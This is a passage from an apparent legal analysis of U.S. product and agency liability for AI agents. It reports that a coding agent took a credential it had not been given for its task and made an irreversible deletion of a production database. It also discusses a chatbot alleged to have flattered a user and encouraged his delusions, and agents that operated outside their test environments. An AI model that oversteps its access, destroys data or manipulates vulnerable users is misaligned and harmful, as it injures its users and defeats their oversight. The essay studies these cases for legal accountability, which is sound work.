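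The developer would also argue that a more cautious model might abandon useful work or ask so many questions that nobody would want it. In *Barker*, the court discussed a similar problem with cars, where moving a fuel tank might prevent one explosion but create a greater danger in more common crashes. Proving that an alternative model would have been better overall is expensive, and the developer can dispute every choice of test.

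The studio could instead argue that the defect was in the ordinary software around the model, which programmers wrote and an expert can read. The studio would not need to explain why the model deleted the folder, because a confirmation step would have stopped the deletion whatever the reason. This argument avoids most of the difficulty of the model's unpredictability, and it is usually the strongest way to frame a claim over an agent's action.

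Some of these controls do more for a plaintiff than others:

- Permissions can rule out a harmful action altogether. An agent that cannot write to a folder cannot empty it.
- Confirmation steps work if the person sees a clear request at the right moment and reads it.
- Spending limits cap a bad purchase but do not prevent it. A $500 limit would stop an order for 400 chairs and let through the wrong $300 flight.
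- Logs prevent nothing by themselves. A missing log is a poor basis for a design claim unless someone could have used it to stop or reverse the damage, though its absence may make every other claim harder to prove.

Third, a plaintiff can argue from the malfunction itself. Section 3 of the third Restatement allows a jury to infer a defect without proof of a specific flaw if the event is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not solely the result of other causes (discussed in Steenson, 1998, *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*). Under the instructions from New Jersey Courts, defects of this kind do not require the usual risk-utility analysis. The Supreme Court of California likewise accepted that circumstantial evidence will often be enough under the consumer-expectation test.

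Inferring a design defect from the failure itself makes sense when a new car's steering fails as it leaves the dealership, because properly designed steering does not do that. The inference is weaker for agents. Even a carefully designed agent will make some errors, so one error does not show that the design was bad. The plaintiff also has to address other possible causes, such as an unclear request, a deployer that granted too much access, or an attacker's hidden instruction. The inference is most plausible when a new agent, with its default settings and a simple request, does something nobody could mistake for part of the task.

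### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

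The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When it ran into a credential problem, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's programming interface (API), which deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. This took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they seemed to be lost too, and Crane had to restore a three-month-old copy.

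In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the token and the request, but adds that Railway later recovered all the data. Deletions in Railway's web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while deletions through the API took effect at once. Crane had complained that every token was all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating them did not make the right choice obvious. Even a token limited to a project could have been too broad for someone who only wanted to manage domains. Neither man is neutral, but their accounts conflict less than their tone suggests.

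When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed rules it had broken, and he presented the list as a confession. The list is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model can write a plausible explanation from the record without access to the real cause. It is better evidence of what the agent's instructions contained. The rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive "git commands", which act on a project's code history, and a request to delete a cloud volume is not a git command. A builder could say that the agent had no rule against this exact act, but a plaintiff could argue that the missing rule was part of the defect.

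Either way, the rule was only text for the model to read. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, observes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. That observation supports a claim over the software around the model. A plaintiff would probably name these alternatives:

| Alternative design | Where it belongs | Effect on this deletion | Evidence that it was feasible |
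|---|---|---|---|
| A confirmation that only a person can complete, such as typing the volume's name | Agent or cloud service | Someone would have seen the request first | Cursor already advertised guardrails against destructive commands, according to Crane |
| No use of credentials that the user did not supply for the task | Agent | The agent could not have used the domain token | Railway's own connection for agents asks users which projects to open and leaves no token on disk |
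| Tokens limited to one type of operation | Cloud service | A domain token could not have deleted storage | Railway already limited some tokens by workspace or project |
| Delayed deletion with an undo option | Cloud service | Crane could have reversed it | Railway's dashboard already had this |
| Backups stored away from the volume | Cloud service | Crane could have restored recent data himself | Railway already kept separate copies for disasters |

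A claim against the agent's builder can rely only on alternatives the builder could have adopted. Dividing blame among the companies is a separate problem. The undo window is the best-supported alternative on the list. Railway extended it to the API within days of the deletion. Courts often exclude later repairs as proof of a defect, but a plaintiff would not need this one because the dashboard already had an undo window before the deletion.

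There is also evidence that Railway knew of the danger. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, the customer antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong production volume through the same API on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the dashboard's safeguard. A person made that mistake, so the risk did not depend on AI, although an agent that can find and use tokens on its own makes such deletions more likely.

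The consumer-expectation test would be an uncertain basis for a claim. Few engineers expect work on a test system to delete live data, but a court could easily regard tokens, environments and API calls as technical matters like those in *Soule*. The malfunction inference is also uncertain because Crane's token and Railway's instant deletion contributed to the loss. They do not rule out a defect in the agent, but they make one harder to infer from the result. Risk-utility is the most promising test. Crane would also have to show a compensable loss. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that the data was recovered, which leaves mostly disruption and extra work, and tort law rarely covers those.

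### What a confirmation step is worth

A safeguard that would have prevented the accident is a reasonable alternative only if it is also worth its cost across everyone who uses the product. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a coding agent makes a destructive error in one of every 200,000 sessions, and each error costs the victim $150,000. The average loss is only $0.75 a session, but ten million sessions would produce about 50 errors and $7.5 million in losses.

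The builder could add a confirmation step that appears only before actions the user cannot undo. Suppose it stops 90 per cent of the errors, which saves $0.675 a session, and interrupts 1 per cent of sessions for 30 seconds each. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, each interruption costs $0.50, or an average of $0.005 a session.

Alternatively, the builder could have the agent ask the user for approval before every action. If a session has 40 tool calls and each approval takes 10 seconds, the user spends 400 seconds, or $6.67 worth of time. The table is based on the generous assumption that this would stop every error.

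| Design | Cost of users' time per session | Remaining losses per session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | $0 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Confirm only irreversible actions | $0.005 | $0.075 | $0.08 |
| Confirm all 40 calls | $6.67 | $0 | $6.67 |

The narrow confirmation saves $135 for every dollar of users' time it takes up, so it is a reasonable alternative, and a builder would struggle to justify leaving it out. Confirming everything costs almost nine times as much as the losses it prevents, and it would do worse in practice because people tune out repeated requests. A plaintiff who proposed only that design would fail under section 2(b). In California the builder would have the burden of proof. It could use the same arithmetic to justify leaving out constant approvals, but not to justify leaving out the narrow confirmation.

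These results depend on the estimates to different degrees. The narrow step would pay for itself even if the error happened only once in 27 million sessions. Confirming everything would break even only if the error happened about once in 22,500 sessions and users caught it every time. Engineering costs would not change the answer much, since $300,000 spread over ten million sessions adds only $0.03 per session.

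The 90 per cent figure is the weak point because it assumes that the software can recognise an irreversible action. A list of dangerous commands that omitted Railway's deletion request would not have helped PocketOS. The builder could also argue that the need for confirmation depends on where the agent works. If it works only on a disposable copy of the data, an error does almost no harm and even a rare interruption may not be worthwhile. A reasonable design might therefore ask for confirmation by default and let users turn it off for test systems.

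Jurors do not have to do this arithmetic, and in a case about a serious injury they may not want to. It is more useful for choosing which alternative design to plead.

### What plaintiffs plead

BakerHostetler lawyers Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) write in *USA Trends and Developments* that complaints against AI companies increasingly focus on how the companies built, tested and marketed their systems, and on which safeguards the systems lacked. The lawyers expect companies to have to explain specific design decisions and the alternatives they considered.

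Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint dated 1 July 2026, is a good example. Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o, had spent weeks confirming his belief that he was Jesus, had written to him as if it were God, and had encouraged him on the day of the attempt. The complaint quotes many of the messages, but its design claims concern choices that OpenAI allegedly made:

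- It turned on a memory feature by default, which stored what Lines disclosed about his health and used it in later replies.
- It gave the model human mannerisms, including expressions of sympathy and promises to stay with him.
- It built the model to flatter and agree with users, and to end replies with questions that kept them talking.
- It did not automatically end conversations about self-harm, although it could stop requests that infringed copyright.
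- It cut safety testing to one week, compared with more than six months for GPT-4.

Lines pleads both of California's tests, so he avoids Harcourt's mistake. He alleges that an ordinary consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage delusions during a mental health crisis, and that the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. The shortened testing matters most to his negligence claim, because under strict liability the jury judges the product, which can have a sound design even if it was badly tested.

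Some of Lines's alternative designs are stronger than others. The comparison with copyright shows that OpenAI could end a conversation automatically, but recognising a request for a protected work is easier than recognising suicidal intent in religious language. Automatic endings might also cut off people who are safer when they keep talking, a disadvantage OpenAI would have to prove under the risk-benefit test. Lines has better evidence in a later exchange. He alleges that in October 2025, after an update, ChatGPT declined a similar request to impersonate a divine being. A changed response to much the same prompt is the sort of evidence needed for a claim about training, although one exchange proves less than many reruns would.

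The complaint also uses OpenAI's published statistics to show that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The complaint calculates this as about 800,000 people, but 0.07 per cent of its figure of 800 million users is 560,000. The error does not undermine the argument, because the risk is foreseeable with either number.

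Someone suing over an agent's action could use most of this approach, pointing to risky default settings, a safeguard the builder already used elsewhere in the same product, and the builder's own records of how often the error occurred. Lines has an advantage over a company like PocketOS because he suffered a bodily injury. But the safeguards he wants depend on software that can interpret what a distressed person means, while an agent that deletes a database has to send a specific command, which ordinary code can recognise and hold until a person approves it.

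## Does the agent's autonomy, or someone else's choices, let the developer off?

Even if the design studio proves that a confirmation step would have saved its folder of finished work, the builder can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, or that the studio caused its own loss by giving the agent too much access. Makers of cars and factory machines have used similar arguments for decades, so American courts have established rules for both.

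### Which harms count

A defect is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Almost every event has many factual causes, so courts also limit liability to harms within the scope of the risk. Under the third Restatement's volume on physical harm, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. The standard example is an adult who hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on a playmate's toe, breaking it. The adult was careless because the child might shoot someone, so an injury caused by the gun's weight is outside the scope of the risk.

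The same mismatch can happen with an agent. Suppose an agent with no spending limit buys an $80 kettle for an office that wanted to spend $50, and a wiring fault in the kettle starts a fire. A limit would have prevented the purchase, but spending limits are meant to prevent overspending, so the agent's developer should not have to pay for the fire.

Judges and juries usually apply this limit by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The defendant need not have foreseen the exact sequence of events. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a contractor had dug up a New York street and put up little protection against traffic. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine lost consciousness, drove into the site and hit a worker, who was splashed with liquid enamel at 400 degrees Fahrenheit. New York's highest court upheld the verdict against the contractor because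 a car entering the site was the obvious danger, even though nobody could have predicted the details of the accident.

The contractor had argued that the driver's behaviour was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that the law treats as breaking the link between a defendant's fault and the harm. California's standard jury instruction on the subject requires the defendant to prove four things:

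1. Another person's misconduct came after the defendant's own conduct.
2. A reasonable person would consider that misconduct a highly unusual response to the situation.
3. The defendant had no reason to expect it.
4. It led to a different kind of harm from the kind the defendant's conduct could have been expected to cause.

### An action nobody predicted

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), by the lawyer Matthew Scherer, suggests that if an AI system learns from its experiences after release, a court might treat those experiences as a superseding cause. A developer today would make the slightly different argument that the agent's choice was a new event between the agent's design and the loss. The developer would point out that no engineer told the agent to delete finished designs, that the same model had handled millions of similar requests properly, and that the deletion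 depended on the studio's own request and folder names.

One weakness of the argument is that superseding causes come from outside the product. Brake failure does not excuse the maker of defective brakes, because the failure is how the defect causes harm. The studio can say the same about the deletion.

The argument would be weak even if a court treated the agent like an independent person. Under section 449 of the second Restatement, if the likelihood of an act is what makes the defendant careless, the act does not excuse the defendant, even when it is a crime. For example, a landlord who leaves the lobby door without a lock can't avoid liability by blaming a burglar. Builders add confirmation steps before deletions because models sometimes choose the wrong files, so that mistake is hardly unexpected.

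The builder's argument is stronger when the harm is unrelated to the missing safeguard. Suppose the agent, while clearing disk space, reads a client's invoices, wrongly concludes that the client is committing fraud and emails the police. A confirmation step for deletions would not have addressed that risk. The client would need to identify another flaw, such as the agent's freedom to contact outsiders, and the builder could dispute whether anyone should have expected the agent to behave this way.

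Foreseeability therefore depends largely on how broadly a court describes the risk. A description as broad as "the agent does something wrong" makes every failure foreseeable and the limit useless, while one as narrow as "the agent deletes this folder on this day" makes no failure foreseeable. The sensible approach is to ask what the proposed safeguard was supposed to prevent, which gives a plaintiff another reason to name a specific safeguard.

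What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that in the summer of 2026 agents that OpenAI had not properly isolated attacked Hugging Face, an online hub for open-source AI. A developer whose agent enters a stranger's computers after that will have trouble calling it unforeseeable.

Excusing developers for actions they didn't predict would also reward ignorance, because a developer that barely tested its agent could predict little of what it would do. Negligence law avoids this by holding developers to what a reasonably careful developer would have known. A developer that tested thoroughly and found no sign of a problem has a much better defence than one that never looked for problems.

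### What California forbids defendants to argue

California has restricted one version of this argument by statute. AB 316, which became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. That includes the model developer, the application builder, a company that retrains someone else's model, and the deployer. The section defines AI as a system that varies in autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", which fits an agent that deletes files. It is not limited to bodily injury or product claims. It does not mention companies that only resell AI, but they would rarely have a reason to blame the system's autonomy.

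Such a defendant may not use the autonomy defence, the argument that it is not responsible because the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Under subdivision (c), the defendant may still present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

The law's effect on the studio's case would probably be as follows. The answers are inferences from the text, not court rulings.

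| The builder's argument | Can the builder make it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the folder on its own initiative, so the company isn't responsible | No | This is the autonomy defence |
| The employee approved every request without reading it, so a confirmation step would not have helped | Yes | It concerns causation |
| Reasonable testing would not have revealed this kind of failure | Yes | It concerns foreseeability |
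| The studio gave the agent access to its only copy of the work | Yes | It concerns the studio's own fault |
| The agent itself was 40 per cent to blame | Probably not | Software is neither a person nor a legal entity |

The arguments in the first and third rows are the hardest to tell apart, because a skilled lawyer could present the autonomy defence as a point about foreseeability. A judge can separate them by asking whether the evidence concerns the developer's conduct, such as what the developer tested and learned, or only the agent's independence. Section 1714.46 does not allow the agent's independence as an excuse.

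Subdivision (c) addresses an industry objection. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even when it was relevant to foreseeability or to someone else's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still present evidence in rebuttal. Amendments in September 2025 then added some of these points to the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025).

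The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had successfully used the defence that AB 316 bars. Its example of an attempt was Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer $812.02. The law firm Baker Botts thinks AB 316 makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway.

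Still, the law could have a small effect. The state's fiscal analysts, in an estimate that the California Senate Rules Committee reproduces, thought that removing a defence might improve plaintiffs' chances and encourage more suits. CITED, an advocacy group that supported the bill, said it would not make any case easier to prove. Section 1714.46 creates no claim and does not attribute the agent's acts to anyone, so it does not settle whose act the deletion was. The studio must still show a defect, or some other wrong, and a loss that the law compensates.

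### The FTC chairman's remarks

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" with wills of their own, according to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026). He compared agents to ordinary tools, which nobody blames for doing what a person told them to do. He said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions. He also suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

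Ferguson's comparison supports only part of what people have taken from it. If a tool does what someone told it to do, the natural defendant is the person who gave the instruction, and Hennis points out that this is often someone at the deployer. But a design-defect claim usually concerns a tool that did something nobody asked for. For example, no one told the agent at PocketOS, the software company that lost its production database in April 2026, to delete it. The comparison may therefore help a plaintiff who alleges direct attribution to whoever gave the instruction, but it gives little guidance on whether a builder should have added a confirmation step.

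The remarks also have no legal force. Brinsa calls them an enforcement instinct, not backed by any rule, statute or court holding. The FTC does not decide private tort suits. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson said this was not the time for new laws, but that lawmakers might consider them if product liability and consumer protection law proved insufficient. Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard for keeping logs. That seems too strong a claim about a conference speech, although a company under investigation would want good logs.

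Ferguson's record suggests a narrower view of developers' liability than the headlines did. In his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate fake consumer reviews. By Brinsa's summary, he would hold the maker of a tool with lawful uses liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the tool to break the law. Under Ferguson, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the original complaint had not alleged such knowledge, or that Rytr's product was inherently deceptive. *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Ferguson told a Senate committee in April 2026 that the FTC shouldn't become the "general all-purpose AI regulator".

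The agency has acted since his speech, however. On 30 September an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan says it reportedly covers safety controls for agents and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. The investigation could produce internal evidence that private plaintiffs struggle to get, though it is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

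### Autopilot and a dropped phone

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) is the closest case with a verdict in which a person and a machine shared control. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

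CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla blamed the crash on driver error, not a design defect. McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to make them pay attention. They also said the name "Autopilot" misled people about what the system could do.

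In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla's share of the total losses of about $129 million was $42.6 million in compensatory damages. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), $19.5 million of this was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Under Florida law Tesla did not have to pay the part that the jury assigned to McGee, who had settled separately.

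This outcome shows that a court can blame an inattentive human without letting the manufacturer off. The jurors gave McGee most of the blame. If they had found that McGee's behaviour was a superseding cause, Tesla would have owed nothing, but they could reasonably reject that view because a driver-monitoring system is meant to catch inattention.

The verdict may not survive Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. In July the attorneys general of all three states asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages,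 that limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises a brief in which a business coalition objects to a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Developers of agents could make a similar objection, though their industry is too young to have many settled standards.

*Benavides* is a defect-liability case, since nobody asked the jury to treat Autopilot's driving as Tesla's own. It also differs from a typical dispute over an agent in several ways that matter:

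- McGee was in the driver's seat and could have braked. An agent's user may be asleep or working on something else, as Sebastian Heyneman was when his agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship. Blaming the user then means blaming an earlier decision, such as granting too much access.
- Autopilot failed to stop a car that McGee was accelerating. An agent that deletes a folder does the damaging act itself, which makes it harder to describe the user as the main cause.
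- Tesla designed the car and the software. An agent's model, tools and permissions often come from different companies, each of which can blame the others.
- The victims suffered death and bodily injury, so they did not have to overcome the economic loss rule, which would defeat many claims over agents.

### Misuse and modification

Florida, like most states, uses comparative fault, so jurors in *Benavides* could assign each party a percentage of the blame. A plaintiff who is partly to blame recovers less, in proportion to that percentage. The Supreme Court of California applied comparative fault to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), so a careless deployer who sues there does not automatically lose. In many other states, a plaintiff who bears more than half the blame recovers nothing.

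Defendants often prefer to argue that the product was misused or modified, because this can defeat the claim completely. Under California's standard jury instruction, the defendant must prove that the misuse or change was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. Ordinary carelessness, such as giving vague instructions or clicking through approval requests, rarely meets that standard because developers know that users do these things. Telling an agent to break into a rival's network is a better example of misuse, although the rival might still ask whether the developer had reason to know that customers were doing this.

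New York's highest court gave manufacturers more protection in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). An employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to speed up production, and the machine crushed a 17-year-old worker's hand. The jury put 40 per cent of the blame on the manufacturer. The court threw out that part of the verdict, reasoning that a manufacturer is not responsible when a later change destroys the safety features of a machine that was reasonably safe when sold.

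A deployer that rewrites an agent's code to remove the confirmation step resembles the employer in *Robinson*, but one that selects "never ask" in the settings does not, because the builder supplied that option. The builder can still argue that the deployer is mostly to blame, or that letting experts turn off confirmations on disposable data is a reasonable design. But it can't treat the use of a setting it supplied as tampering. Connecting new tools or credentials is also ordinary use for a product meant to work with the customer's accounts.

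Hennis explains that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. A consultancy that rebuilt an agent for its clients could therefore take on the original builder's liability.

### When the model is only a component

Under section 5 of the third Restatement, a component supplier can be liable if the part was itself defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in an integration that made the finished product defective. Judge Conway applied the same type of rule to Google in the Character.AI case.

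A general-purpose model is hard to fit into the first half of the rule. Unlike a steel bolt, which has a specified strength, a model has no single correct behaviour, and the same tendency to work around obstacles may be useful in one product and dangerous in another. Running the model in several builders' products could test the claim. If it often destroys data in all of them, even under clear instructions not to, the model itself looks defective. If the problem appears in only one product, the cause is more likely how that builder used the model.

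Under the second half, the evidence would concern what the two companies did together. A model developer probably has not participated substantially if it only publishes general documentation and sells access on standard terms. It probably has if its engineers helped the builder write the agent's instructions, choose its tools and decide when the agent should ask for approval. This test could discourage model developers from helping builders with safety. Courts could reduce that problem by distinguishing general safety advice from joint decisions about a particular product, though a developer that joined in those decisions should not escape liability just because it meant well.

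A developer that builds agents on its own models can't use the component rule to blame the builder, since it is both.

### What contracts can move

Companies in the supply chain can agree in advance on who bears a loss. A builder's terms might exclude lost profits, cap its liability at the fees paid in the past year, or require the deployer to cover claims by outsiders. If a firm pays $40 a month for an agent under such a cap, it could recover at most $480 under the contract, even if the agent destroys records worth $100,000. Model developers may impose similar terms on builders, who may then bear much of the risk.

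These terms have limits. Under section 18 of the third Restatement, a seller of a new product can't use a disclaimer to avoid an otherwise valid product claim for injury to a person. A deployer's promise to cover the developer's losses doesn't stop an injured outsider from suing the developer. It only lets the developer seek repayment from the deployer, which may be worth little if the deployer is a small firm without insurance. Baker Botts advises companies to allocate responsibility clearly in their contracts, check their vendors and keep records of how they deploy AI.

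### Dividing the PocketOS loss

The PocketOS deletion involved four companies: PocketOS itself, the application builder Cursor, the model developer Anthropic and the cloud provider Railway. The steps below assume that California law applies and that PocketOS is the plaintiff.

Neither Cursor nor Anthropic could defend itself by arguing that the agent caused the loss on its own. Both could still dispute that the loss was foreseeable, but deleting the wrong data is an obvious risk for a coding agent with command-line access.

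The second step is to look for a superseding cause. Cursor could point to the token that PocketOS had left in an unrelated file, and to Railway's decision to delete volumes instantly on request. Neither seems extraordinary. Engineers often leave credentials where they shouldn't, and many services carry out authorised requests. Railway could call the agent's behaviour bizarre, but one of its customers had deleted the wrong volume in the same way eleven days earlier. These facts are better treated as reasons to share the blame.

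The third step is to check for misuse or modification. PocketOS was using a coding agent for routine coding work, so neither defence should succeed unless PocketOS had altered the software to disable one of Cursor's protections.

The fourth step is to decide whether Anthropic is more than a component supplier. PocketOS would need evidence, beyond the single deletion, that the model itself was defective or that Anthropic helped design the relevant part of Cursor's agent.

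**Step 5: compare fault.** The table sets out the main arguments.

| Company | Argument against it | Its best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its model went looking for credentials and ignored instructions to be careful | It supplied a general-purpose model and did not choose the agent's controls |
| Cursor | Its agent could use a credential nobody had given it for the task, and nothing made it stop and ask | The token and the instant deletion were outside its control |
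| Railway | It let a token created to manage web domains delete storage, and offered no undo period for such requests | It already offered narrower tokens, and PocketOS chose a broad one |
| PocketOS | It left a powerful token within the agent's reach and had no recent backup elsewhere | It did not know how much the token allowed |

PocketOS's reply has some support because, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, the company had not realised that the token allowed that kind of access. The employee who gave the agent its task would probably not bear a separate share of responsibility, because employers are normally liable for their employees' carelessness at work.

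**Step 6 is to calculate the recovery.** Suppose, for illustration, that PocketOS has a compensable loss of $100,000 and a jury assigns 40 per cent of the fault to Railway, 30 per cent to PocketOS, 25 per cent to Cursor and 5 per cent to Anthropic. PocketOS could recover $70,000. In California, defendants are jointly responsible for a victim's financial losses, so PocketOS could collect all $70,000 from Cursor, which could then seek contributions from Railway and Anthropic. If the jury assigned 55 per cent of the fault to PocketOS, the company would recover $45,000 in California and nothing in a state that bars plaintiffs who are mostly to blame.

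**Step 7 applies the contracts and the economic loss rule**, which could reduce the figure to almost nothing. The terms PocketOS accepted from Cursor and Railway might cap its recovery, and because Railway restored the data, the economic loss rule would probably bar most of what is left.

The car rental companies that depended on PocketOS had no say in the choice of Cursor or the handling of the token, so a jury would have little reason to blame them. But their losses were also financial, which would probably leave them with contract claims against PocketOS. If they sued in California, section 1714.46 would also prevent PocketOS, as a company that used AI, from defending itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

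## Which other doctrines could make the act itself the developer's?

In the PocketOS calculation, each company that lost money had made some mistake of its own, but an employer can owe money without having made one. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist on the way to a customer, the employer has to compensate the cyclist even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver perfectly. This rule, called vicarious liability, covers torts that employees commit "while acting within the scope of their employment", in the version reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. A plaintiff who could apply it to the developer of an AI agent would not have to propose a safer design or explain why the model went wrong.

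### Tools and employees

The rule applies only to persons, and software is not a person. Under section 1.04, comment e, of the third Restatement of Agency (2006), a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal, meaning the person for whom an agent acts. It is an instrumentality, or tool, of whoever uses it. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, the Duke law professor who drafted that Restatement, compares such programs to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Engineers' use of the word "agent" in "AI agent" therefore has no legal effect. Nearly every state has adopted a statute on electronic transactions that uses the term "electronic agents", but its official commentary also describes them as tools of the people who use them.

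If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user is in the same position as the owner of any other faulty tool. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was on a "frolic", pursuing private business during working hours. DeMott thinks a malfunctioning program is nothing like that employee. On this view, the accounting firm whose email agent sent a client's file to a stranger could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent was on a frolic.

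The tool rule attributes only the act, and most torts also require carelessness or intent. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning is still driving the car, but is not negligent. Similarly, the client would have to show that someone at the firm was careless, perhaps by letting the agent send messages when it only needed to file them. If a human assistant had carelessly sent the file, the firm would have had to pay even if nobody else there was at fault. A firm that replaces the assistant with software may therefore owe its clients less for the same mistake. Intent is even harder to prove than carelessness, which matters under the hacking statutes.

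Contracts are different because a person who makes a promise is generally bound by it even without fault. The tool rule is therefore most useful to outsiders when an agent buys or promises something, and they could do worse if the law treated the software as a true agent. DeMott describes a company that sold scrap railcars to a man whose email address ended in recoveryexpress.com. His cheque bounced, so the seller sued Recovery Express. The court refused to hold Recovery Express to the deal because a company email address alone is not enough to show what its holder may agree to. If courts applied that test to software, a supplier that received an order from a firm's agent would have to show that the firm itself had made the order look authorised.

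### Whose tool is a hosted agent?

The typewriter comparison assumes a single user who owns the machine and presses the keys. In the email example, the accounting firm chose the task, the application builder wrote the standing instructions and ran the software, and the model developer's computers may have worked out each step. Comment e gives no test for which of them was using the agent.

The firm is the natural answer, since it opened the account and the work was for its benefit, but a court that focused on control might hesitate. In a British case, *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured a man. Although the hire contract called the driver the stevedores' employee, the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because the stevedores could tell him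 what to lift but not how to work the crane. American courts ask a similar question about borrowed workers. In the same way, the accounting firm told the agent what to do, and the builder's software determined how.

But the crane driver was a person whose carelessness the law could attribute to an employer, and no employee of the builder chose to send the file. Even if a court called the agent the builder's tool, the client would still have to show that the builder was careless in making or running it. That is a negligence claim and would use much the same evidence as a design claim.

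Earning money from the agent would not be enough to make the builder responsible. In *Batzel v. Smith*, the case about the newsletter editor and the stolen-art accusation, the plaintiff also sued the newsletter's commercial sponsor, which had provided $8,000. DeMott reports that all the judges agreed the sponsor was not vicariously liable because it had no right to control what the editor published. A builder has more control than that sponsor did, since it can rewrite the agent's instructions, but its subscription income does not strengthen the case for liability.

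The tool rule clearly applies to the developer when the developer is also the deployer, for example when it tests an unreleased agent or uses an agent to answer its own customers' emails. It might also apply to a developer whose staff watch customers' sessions and steer the agent as it works. In each case the developer is responsible because it used the agent, regardless of having built it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

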